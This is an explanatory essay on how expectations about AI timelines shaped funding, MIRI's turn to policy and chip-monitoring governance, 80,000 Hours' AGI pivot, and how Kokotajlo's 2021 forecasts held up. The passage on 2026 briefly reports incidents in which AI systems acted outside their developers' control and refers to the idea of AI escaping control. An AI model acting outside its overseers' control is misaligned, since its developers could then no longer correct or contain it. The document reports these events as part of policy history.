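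Berger later described a similar expectation in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He admitted that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had thought that AI need not slow down, but on some level had expected it to. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. People could expect a slowdown without accepting Cotra's model, and critics find it much harder to challenge an unexamined expectation than a published forecast.

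The funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, then increased its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024, by its final count, to $157 million in 2025. It made more than 200 grants and simplified the approval process so that staff could move faster. Technical safety was still at most about 16% of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

Berger credited the increase mainly to better models. Early in 2025 his staff concluded that the field no longer lacked useful research directions, because safety researchers could now run informative experiments on capable systems. They thought it now needed money and people. Shorter timelines could also explain the change, as they could the earlier turn to existing models.

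The order of events slightly favours Berger's explanation. Berger wrote in March 2026 that the leadership had been paying closer attention to short timelines "in recent months", which was after it had approved most of the 2025 grants. But one of its goals for early 2025 was already to prepare a faster response in case AI arrived soon. Claire Zabel, who now leads that work, is building a team and choosing projects.

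Short timelines have not led Coefficient Giving to spend as fast as it can. Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise much in 2026, although Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Its staff don't have time to both expand existing groups and help start new ones, and Berger preferred long-term growth if he had to choose. Some teams would concentrate on organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, many of those organisations will be too new to help. Berger described the funder's approach as spreading its bets across different futures, and in 2026 these still include several in which new organisations have time to develop.

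## Why did effort move towards policy and governance after 2022?

After 2022, more people in the field began working on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that control how people build and use AI. One reason was the fear that alignment research would not be finished before powerful AI arrived. Some of them had feared this for years but turned to politics only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and politicians started to listen. Technical research also kept growing.

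### More time or faster research?

In a discussion of one of MIRI's 2024 newsletters, a commenter argued that the field should maximise the delay to powerful AI multiplied by the rate at which researchers learn about alignment. Counting all the remaining years, and not just the extra ones, gives a rough formula:

alignment progress = years left × progress per year.

The sooner people expect powerful AI, the more a year's delay is worth compared with faster research. An extra year adds as much progress as a 20% research speed-up if powerful AI is five years away, but only as much as a 5% speed-up if it is twenty years away.

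Delay matters even more if a partial solution is useless. Suppose alignment needs thirty years of work at the present rate, and powerful AI is ten years away. Doubling the rate would still leave a third of the work undone, but a twenty-year delay would allow enough time to finish it.

The commenter argued that an extra year is worth little if nobody does useful research in it. The formula also leaves out the chance of getting the extra year. Governments usually act slowly, so a short timeline makes an extra year more valuable but harder to get. Simeon Campos expected little from national policy before 2030, which gave people with short timelines a reason to work with companies instead. To prefer policy, they needed some sign that governments would move faster than he expected.

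Some policy work doesn't depend on this calculation. A law that makes companies test their models before release may be useful whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

### A letter and a sentence

The first big public campaign came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 31,000.

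The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave no date for AGI. It objected that developers were in an "out-of-control race" and were not planning carefully enough for the consequences. People could share this concern about speed without agreeing on a forecast. By itself, the six-month pause it called for would have done little for alignment research, adding only 10% to the time available if AGI was five years away. The pause made more sense as a chance to agree on safety rules and to show that the industry could stop, but no leading developer paused.

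On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading machine learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Coalition of AI leaders sees 'societal-scale risks' from the technology's misuse* (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 375 on the first day.

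The sentence contains no date or proposal, so people who expected AGI in 2028 and people who expected it in 2070 could both sign it. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers' preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy, since several signatories ran companies building the technology.

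The statement helped change what politicians would discuss. Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Center for AI Safety, also said that other organisations it supported had contributed to the British government's AI Safety Summit and President Biden's executive order on AI, both in late 2023. Open Philanthropy was judging its own grants, and it conceded that its part in the year's main developments was sometimes modest. Its support in 2023 depended partly on policy groups that already existed and that gained an audience because of ChatGPT. The Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the larger groups, dates from 2018, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology from 2019.

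### MIRI takes up politics

MIRI changed more than most organizations in the field. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood the problem far better.

Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments might act. Until shortly before then, MIRI had put much more hope in alignment research because a worldwide agreement looked so difficult. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff expected. Those staff already had short timelines, but some now thought it more plausible that AI companies could build a catastrophic system with few or no further advances in algorithms.

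The political surprises were larger. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

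On its current website, MIRI says that in 2017 it became more concerned about AI arriving soon, in 2020 it grew pessimistic about research finishing in time, and in 2023, after ChatGPT, it shifted much of its effort to communication. If short timelines had been enough, it could have turned to politics in 2020, but it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. Pessimism about timing explains why MIRI left technical research, and ChatGPT explains why it chose politics and did so in 2023.

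Bourgon, of MIRI, called political efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed. In a dissent printed with the announcement, a colleague argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The colleague wanted more technical work on safety standards, and evidence-based arguments to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies rather than philosophical arguments to the public. The colleague also doubted that regulation would achieve much in the following one to three years.

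### Asking for everything

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) decided against modest policy proposals because it expected legislators to weaken them into ineffective compromises. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, before it was too late. It thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned systems smarter than people would kill everyone.

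Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. Gretta Duleba, who ran its communications, replied that many organisations were already taking that approach, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but expressed weaker views in public. She also thought audiences were tired of ordinary political language, and that only the full message could justify such drastic measures. MIRI would leave protests to others. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it believed that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late.

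As a smaller request, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to. A politician could support this without accepting that AI will kill everyone. It may also suit someone unsure about timelines, since it prepares for AGI arriving early and sacrifices little if AGI arrives late.

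In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team to do the detailed work that an off switch requires. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the team's early output included advice to American officials on AI models that anyone can download and on government purchasing of AI, and comments on a United Nations report. Its main research questions were whether governments could monitor the chips used to train frontier models and what an international halt would look like. By late 2025 the team had published a draft international agreement and was turning to narrower questions, such as how to verify that nobody has tampered with a chip and what laws would require the check.

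MIRI's staff and money moved as well. MIRI (2025) had about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and projected median spending of about $8 million for 2026:

| Part of the budget | Projected for 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | Communications and some governance work |
| Research | $2.3 million | Most governance work |
| Operations | $2.6 million | Administration and running costs |

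MIRI also hired a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council (Stewart, 2025, *MIRI Newsletter 124*). Its leaders had not known whether donors who had funded mathematics would fund policy work. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, short of a $6 million target (MIRI, 2026, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI when MIRI was mainly a research group.

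### The alignment work that stayed

MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team through the 2017 change of forecast and the failure of the engineering programme, but the team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI cited timelines more plainly for this change than for any other it made after 2022. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group for which MIRI would only handle the money, but decided against both. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team.

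Some readers thought this contradicted the new strategy. One asked why MIRI would stop supporting research into problems that somebody has to solve before a pause ends, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking to the team, concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda.

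MIRI could also want more time without funding much research because Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of ability. They wanted humanity to pursue ways of enhancing human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view the extra time has to last decades, which helps explain why MIRI asked for an indefinite halt when the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for six months.

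### Did technical research shrink?

Few organisations followed MIRI in cutting technical work. The 2025 count that put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers also separates technical researchers from people in governance, policy and advocacy:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 |
| Non-technical share | 25% | 45% |

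Technical research doubled while its share fell. The same list shows MIRI's ten-person technical group closing in 2024 and includes MIRI again as a five-person advocacy group. However, new organisations employed far more researchers than MIRI lost.

The fivefold rise in non-technical work is probably an overestimate. Organisations founded before 2023 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical workers listed for 2025. If the 2022 estimate of 100 had counted everyone at these organisations, they would have had to nearly triple in size on average, so the estimate probably missed some people. Groups founded in 2023 or later also employ similar shares of both workforces, about 40% of non-technical staff and about 39% of active technical staff. Governance has probably gained on technical research since 2022, but by less than the table suggests.

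Two other corrections would lower the governance share in the count. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on questions specifically relevant to transformative AI. The count listed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there estimated 18. The same researcher warned that the method left out many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Google Scholar data do point to strong growth in governance. In 2022, 45 researchers listed it as an interest, and by 2025 more than 300 did.

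Governments employ much of the new staff. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. The count includes about 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the European office and 10 at the American institute. Fifty of the British staff are technical because the institute tests AI models itself, so the growth of government work also added to technical research. Paul Christiano, whose arguments had helped persuade researchers to work on existing models, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

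Funders also paid for both technical and governance work. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical safety in 2025. The research group FAR.AI planned to use its new money to grow from 15 technical researchers to more than 30 and to open a technical governance division, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Expecting AI soon could push people towards technical work as easily as towards politics. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem within four years. Research was a natural choice for the team's leaders, who had access to the company's models and computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

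Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on readiness for AGI, also left that year. He wrote that the gaps in the world's readiness were so large that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Someone who plans a whole career in policy may be worried about AGI without expecting it in the next two or three years.

By 2026 the preference for policy was strong among people who run organisations in the field. Before a summit on existential risk that February, the organisers asked attendees to choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. The 59 people whose answers the organisers published had a median forecast of 2033 for AGI.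 A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared their outlook and had given them similar essays to read. The question was also about extra resources, so some attendees may have thought technical research was important but already well funded.

### Laws and promises

The effort had some early successes. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would define which risks were intolerable. That month the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test and monitor models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. In Washington, four senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney, had proposed a framework for extreme AI risks.

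Much of this policy work did not last. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Company promises were also easier to revise than laws. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most extensive binding law on AI. MIRI's governance team joined working groups on the Act's code of practice and tried to make the rules cover misaligned AI. But the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the United States, New York has gone further than the federal government, with a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE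 Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Public alarm rose sharply in 2026, mostly because of events inside AI companies. MIRI listed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, and calls by chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown. Amodei's essay in September was the best known of these calls. MIRI's campaign did not cause the resignation or the security failures, but it may have helped people interpret them, because the idea that an AI might escape control was already familiar. Bourgon had given this as a reason for starting early, writing in 2024 that even if politicians would not yet stop large training runs, others could build on the groundwork if a major but survivable AI disaster alarmed them later.

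Governments responded mainly with talks and voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord, not enforceable in court, under which the companies would use internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and would also set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In late August, *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) described a joint statement by ministers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States that included three paragraphs on AI. Nearly all of this would have seemed ambitious to people working on AI governance a few years earlier,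 but it is still very far from the halt that MIRI wants.

Trump was the most important opponent of binding rules. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026) that he dismissed the case for them two weeks before he signed the accord. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national regulation days earlier.

### Too late, too soon or counterproductive?

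Several people who welcomed MIRI's change of strategy had wanted it years before. One reader thought MIRI should never have sold the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it had helped found in 2006, because a well-known event might have helped it advocate. MIRI accepted part of this criticism when it asked people who had long known about the danger to stop discussing it only with one another. Starting earlier would not have produced an audience like the one ChatGPT attracted, because politicians had little to react to in 2018. But people could have drafted bills, studied how to monitor chips and trained staff for government, since that work takes years and doesn't depend on public attention.

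A dissenting colleague at MIRI made the opposite criticism, that it had moved too soon, and events since 2024 give this some support. Nearly three years later, the United States still relied mostly on voluntary commitments for frontier AI. The colleague wanted to give regulators and companies better technical evidence instead, and the British institute has built much of its work around testing. But the colleague also expected influencing AI companies to achieve more in the short term than regulation, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge is evidence against that.

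Others feared that campaigning would backfire. A commenter on the 2024 newsletter expected AI companies to find respected researchers who would tell Congress that the case for a shutdown was wrong. The commenter also thought that critics MIRI had not answered might stop arguing with it and start telling outsiders that it was not credible, and said MIRI had spent little effort on these critics. An ally replied that policymakers new to the subject deserved more of MIRI's time than people with settled views. MIRI's bluntness has not shut it out of politics so far. Bourgon testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons in 2025, and MIRI says several members of Congress told it that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had influenced their thinking.

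It is hard to tell how much of the opposition to regulation is a reaction to such campaigns. Companies that expect to earn billions from AI would have resisted limits anyway, and American politicians who worry about China could oppose a halt without having read MIRI's proposals. Another prediction was that the new strategy would fail in politics and discourage people from doing technical research. That is easier to check, and the number of technical researchers has kept rising.

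The strongest objection was that advocacy might make no difference even if governments eventually acted. The commenter who raised it thought governments would agree to a halt only after a warning shot, an accident serious enough to frighten everyone, and might not need persuading then. The incidents of 2026 were a mild test of this. They frightened enough people for the heads of leading companies to ask for a slower pace, but the main result in the United States was an unenforceable accord. If a larger accident makes governments want a halt, they will still need a way to check that nobody is secretly training a more powerful system, and MIRI's governance team is one of the few groups working on this.

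## Why did effective altruist organisations reorganise around AI?

Many people who work on AI safety and policy first came across the subject through effective altruism (EA), whose members also pay for mosquito nets, campaign against factory farming, and try to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. During the 2020s, several EA organisations turned more of their attention to AI. The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI, partly because AGI might arrive by 2030.

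### From global poverty to AI

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the movement's early surveys, which began in 2015. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to pick one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, which covers AI and other catastrophic risks. About 42% had changed their main cause since joining, and 57% of those (about 24% of the whole sample) had moved away from global poverty.

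By 2024 AI had caught up with global health and poverty, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. Asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave on average 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to the long-term future and 24% to animals. Highly involved members gave the long-term future 39%, compared with 30% among the less involved. The people who run the movement's organisations are presumably highly involved, so they probably favoured AI more than the average member did.

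Shorter timelines can't explain all of this rise. AI's rating had gone up steadily since the surveys first included it, even in the years before ChatGPT. Animal welfare's rating also rose, which can't have much to do with AI timelines.

Some organisations had also shifted towards AI before 2025. In early 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, held more than 25 private conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), he reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly because existing groups had redirected their effort and partly because new people had joined.

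### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours publishes articles and a podcast, advises people individually on their careers and runs a job board. Many people discover effective altruism through it. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey had named it as important for getting involved, more than named anything else.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but only about 12 of the 38 podcast episodes it released in 2024 were about AI. Niel Bowerman had become chief executive that January. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and that this was much sooner than most of his colleagues would have predicted five years earlier. He added that people could still influence the laws and norms around AI before governments and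 companies settled them, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

| Programme | Before | After March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About a third of 2024 episodes on AI | About 80% on AI, as a tentative plan for two years |
| Articles | Research on careers in many causes | Almost nothing new that is unrelated to AGI |
| Job board | Roles in many causes | Non-AI roles remain, but have to meet a higher standard |
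| Individual advice | Already favoured people interested in AI | Staff also approach people who could soon contribute to AI safety |
| Video | Occasional videos | A new channel about AI |

The organisation cut back its work on building the effective altruist community and expected to do little or no research into careers outside AI. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a commercial edition of its general career guide. It judged new work by how much that work would help make AI go better, so an article about pandemics could still qualify if AI made them more likely.

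Timelines also affected which kinds of help the organisation considered worthwhile. From 2018 to January 2021 it drew up lists of promising candidates for employers, but it paused this service when early data suggested that individual advice was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, when it knew more candidates, employers had more jobs to fill, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon. Shorter timelines made programmes with quick results more attractive. A list of candidates can fill a job within months, whereas advice to a student may take years to have an effect. By mid-2025 the organisation had run 491 searches and knew of 24 (about 5%) in which its list had probably affected who got the job.

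The review says the change "has gone well internally", with more energy and excitement among staff. It also says it is more positive than a longer document would have been, because problems are harder to explain briefly. The first long video on the new channel, about a scenario of very fast AI progress called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review, though that figure doesn't show how many viewers changed careers.

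### Betting on one cause

Members debated the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A critic who worked on AI full-time argued that existential risk is the top priority only if one gives great weight to future generations, and that the movement should hedge against that view being wrong. Others replied that people can want to survive the next few years without any theory about future generations. Short timelines strengthen this reply, because the victims would be people alive now. But another commenter pointed out that the reply shows only that work on existential risk is valuable, while the critic had asked whether it does more good per dollar than helping animals or preventing malaria.

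Whether AI safety work saves lives more cheaply than global health charities depends on how much it reduces the risk of human extinction. If, for example, $1 billion of safety work cut that risk by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average. That is $1,250 per life, less than the few thousand dollars the best malaria charities usually need. If the same money cut the risk by one in a million, each life would cost $125,000. A shorter timeline makes it clearer whose lives are at stake, but it doesn't show how much the work would reduce the risk.

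Another reader asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI progress levelled off. Arden Koehler, who leads the 80,000 Hours website, replied for the organisation, conceding that its reputation might suffer. She thought a slowdown would be worse for its influence but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having stated an uncertain view. A commenter remarked that people who raise this worry rarely consider the credit the organisation would earn if it were right. Bowerman had called the decision a bet and described 2030 as only plausible, so slower progress wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. But readers tend to remember a date better than the caveats around it, and anyone who changed career because of it would lose more than the organisation would.

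### The way into the movement

The most common objection was that the movement would lose a neutral place to send newcomers. An organiser at the University of Chicago said that his group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to sign up for a career call, but would probably stop doing so. The organisers had presented the calls as useful for every cause. A supporter of the change replied that an adviser with strong views about AI should admit them, and that the old appearance of openness had been less honest.

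Bowerman said that his organisation existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit people to effective altruism. A critic replied that it recruited them anyway. The survey supports the critic on this point, and losing those recruits could also affect AI safety. The translator of the French career guide recalled finding effective altruism through the website while looking for general career advice, and was sure he would have ignored a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in 2024 he gave more to AI than to any other cause.

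Several people suggested starting a separate AI organisation and leaving 80,000 Hours as it was. Koehler replied that the matter was urgent and starting a new organisation would take a lot of time, but that a separate website was still possible. The staff decided to keep presenting 80,000 Hours as an organisation that helps people do good with their careers in general. This reduces the risk of driving newcomers away, but makes it more likely that people will arrive expecting broader advice than they get.

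Some readers objected to how 80,000 Hours had made the change. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer whom it had helped move from medicine to biosecurity complained that it had not consulted or warned the community. Advance notice would have given other advisers, such as Probably Good, time to expand. One reply was that a warning would mostly have reduced the shock. Another was that the announcement made official what had long been true, which slightly softened the newcomer's view. Chana Messinger, who runs the organisation's video programme, said it had been discussing the issue for more than a year. If so, it could probably have given other advisers a few months' notice without delaying anything important.

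The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had the opposite complaint, that the new strategy was too hopeful. He thought nobody had a credible plan for making AGI go well, and that the organisation had done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies. He wanted it to campaign for a complete halt, as MIRI does. Koehler answered that research into how a pause could work would fit the new strategy. But she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, and she doubted that the whole world would stop developing it.

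### Longer timelines, same strategy

Bowerman's announcement set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but the announcement didn't list any.

Some of the evidence for AGI by 2030 was weak. Bowerman had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, and a critic pointed out that an AI could satisfy that question by passing a few tests, such as assembling a complicated model car, without being able to do a job that takes weeks. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre measure of AGI, and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. In another reply, a colleague then used the same question to discount a 2022 tournament in which expert forecasters had expected slower progress, noting that the Metaculus forecast had moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years.

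The announcement came when short timelines were especially popular. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, connected their spread to OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He made this connection in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode recorded in January 2026. By his summary, forecasts had by then become longer than they were before those models appeared.

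80,000 Hours then changed its wording but kept its strategy. Until January 2026, its announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". The current version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), refers to AGI within the next decade. According to a note, the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but puts neither probability above 50%. Its median could therefore be in the early 2030s or well after 2035.

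If the decision had depended on the 2030 date, longer forecasts should have led to at least a partial return to other causes. The last section of Wiblin's episode, "Even long timelines are short", suggests why they didn't. AGI in 2035 would still come early in the career of a student who asks for advice today. But nobody can refute a belief that broad for another ten years, so the organisation now has even more need than in 2025 to say what would make it reverse its decision.

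By August 2026, opinion had swung back towards faster progress, as Wiblin (2026) described in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In its strategy document that May, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will probably exist by 2040 and perhaps much sooner. It chose a conservative date so that the document would not go out of date quickly. It also wrote that it would change its activities if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but again did not say what evidence would change its mind.

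Koehler responded to a similar criticism, that the organisation was telling people it had finished working out how to do the most good. She argued that everyone who tries to do good has to aim at some intermediate goal. That is a fair defence of choosing a goal, but it leaves open when to reconsider the choice.

### Organisations that kept several causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and supports local groups. In 2024 its chief executive, Zach Robinson, announced a "principles-first" approach of teaching people how to compare ways of doing good without steering them towards one cause. His chief of staff wrote under the 2025 announcement that the approach had not changed. The chief of staff agreed that AI risk was critically important, but thought the Centre would do the most good by getting more people to apply the movement's principles.

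The two organisations therefore agreed about AI's importance but made different choices. Delaney's argument that people with the same forecast can reasonably do different work applies to organisations too. The Centre's decision also made the other organisation's decision easier, because Bowerman could name the Centre as a place where community building would continue.

Rethink Priorities took on AI work alongside its other causes. By early 2024 it had started a think tank on AI policy. Its plans for 2026 included a new AI strategy team, research on whether AI systems could have minds, and work on how to compare different causes. It budgeted $7.5 million for the year if it did not grow, and thought it could use at least $9.3 million well. A research organisation can add a team when it finds the funding. It was harder for 80,000 Hours to cover AI alongside other causes, because its website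 can feature only a few subjects prominently and each new article on another cause took writers away from AI.

### Why did the change come in 2025?

The organisation had considered AI important for nine years, so this alone can't explain the timing. Its forecast had changed more recently, and Bowerman gave that change as his first reason. He also wrote that other people in the movement had pressed the staff on whether their plans matched their timelines, which suggests that some staff had expected AGI soon but had not yet acted on that belief.

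The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 probably delayed the decision. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and the head of 80,000 Hours left to run its parent charity through the aftermath. According to the review, more than a year of interim leadership made ambitious long-term plans difficult, and the organisation was stable enough to develop its focus only after it appointed Bowerman as chief executive. He might have wanted a new strategy in any case, but the organisation had resumed its search for job candidates in 2023, before he took charge, partly because it expected AI sooner.

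The collapse of FTX was a reason not to concentrate on a single cause. The critic who worked on AI recalled that the movement had recently been moving away from betting everything on the long-term future, and that 80,000 Hours had just given factory farming and great power war more prominence on its list of problems. He thought this was right.

The influence of funders' preferences is harder to assess. Coefficient Giving was spending much more on AI safety that year, and an organisation that depends on donations has reason to pay attention to such changes. The announcement didn't mention donors and, according to the review, 80,000 Hours was not raising money at the time, but its existing donors could still have influenced it.

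Messinger pointed out that public interest in AI made the change more attractive, because newcomers no longer found the subject abstract. But Koehler thought the new focus was worthwhile even though it might shrink the organisation's audience. If the organisation had mainly been following public interest, it would have expected its audience to grow.

### Other causes since the change

Critics feared that other causes would lose recruits, and 80,000 Hours' job board showed one early sign of this. By mid-2025 the board's staff were relying more on outside evaluators for roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and said they might miss less established groups. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that the organisation had grown to 50 staff and planned to publish its new career guide, with two added chapters on AI, in May 2026.

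Other causes still receive funding. Most of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 went to things other than technical AI safety. One group that funds research on wild animal welfare made 15 grants that year, including its first in Costa Rica, Italy, Serbia and Tanzania.

These figures can't show whether the critics were right, because the critics predicted the loss of people who would never hear about the other causes. The most recent survey answers are from 2024, before the change. A student who might have discovered factory farming through 80,000 Hours in 2025 may not look for a full-time job until 2028 or later, so a shortage of applicants could take several years to appear. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers could grow in that time, although one critic described such groups as "minnows" beside 80,000 Hours.

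## Which of the forecasts behind these decisions have held up?

Most of the forecasts behind these decisions are for dates that have not passed. In 2017, MIRI thought AGI before 2035 had become more likely. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and Cotra's 2020 median for it was about 2050. Even after those dates pass, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 10% was the right probability.

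By most definitions AGI has not arrived, so the only arrival dates that can already have failed are ones that were too early. These include Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 and the five-year timelines that MacAskill remembers from 2017. Counting failed dates would therefore favor people with long timelines. It is fairer to check what forecasters expected along the way, such as how much AI companies would earn or how well models would write code, and a few forecasters wrote down enough of these expectations to score.

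### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote his best guess at what would happen in 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that guess had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with him and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

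| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune large models into chatbots that people pay for | Right |
| 2023 | Extreme hype, and enough revenue to recoup training costs within about a year | Largely right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially larger model | Wrong |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong, it got worse |
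| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips | Right, but American export controls began in 2022 |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads and helps split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Early: a program called Cicero did well in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| 2025 | Developers improve results by letting models work longer before answering | Right |
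| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots | Right, though Kokotajlo now says billions use them |

Kokotajlo sometimes predicted a result correctly but was wrong about how it would come about. He expected developers to produce assistants by training language models on games, but they mostly used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong about propaganda, but that subtle manipulation would be hard for outsiders to detect. He also assumed in the story that Kamala Harris won the 2024 election.

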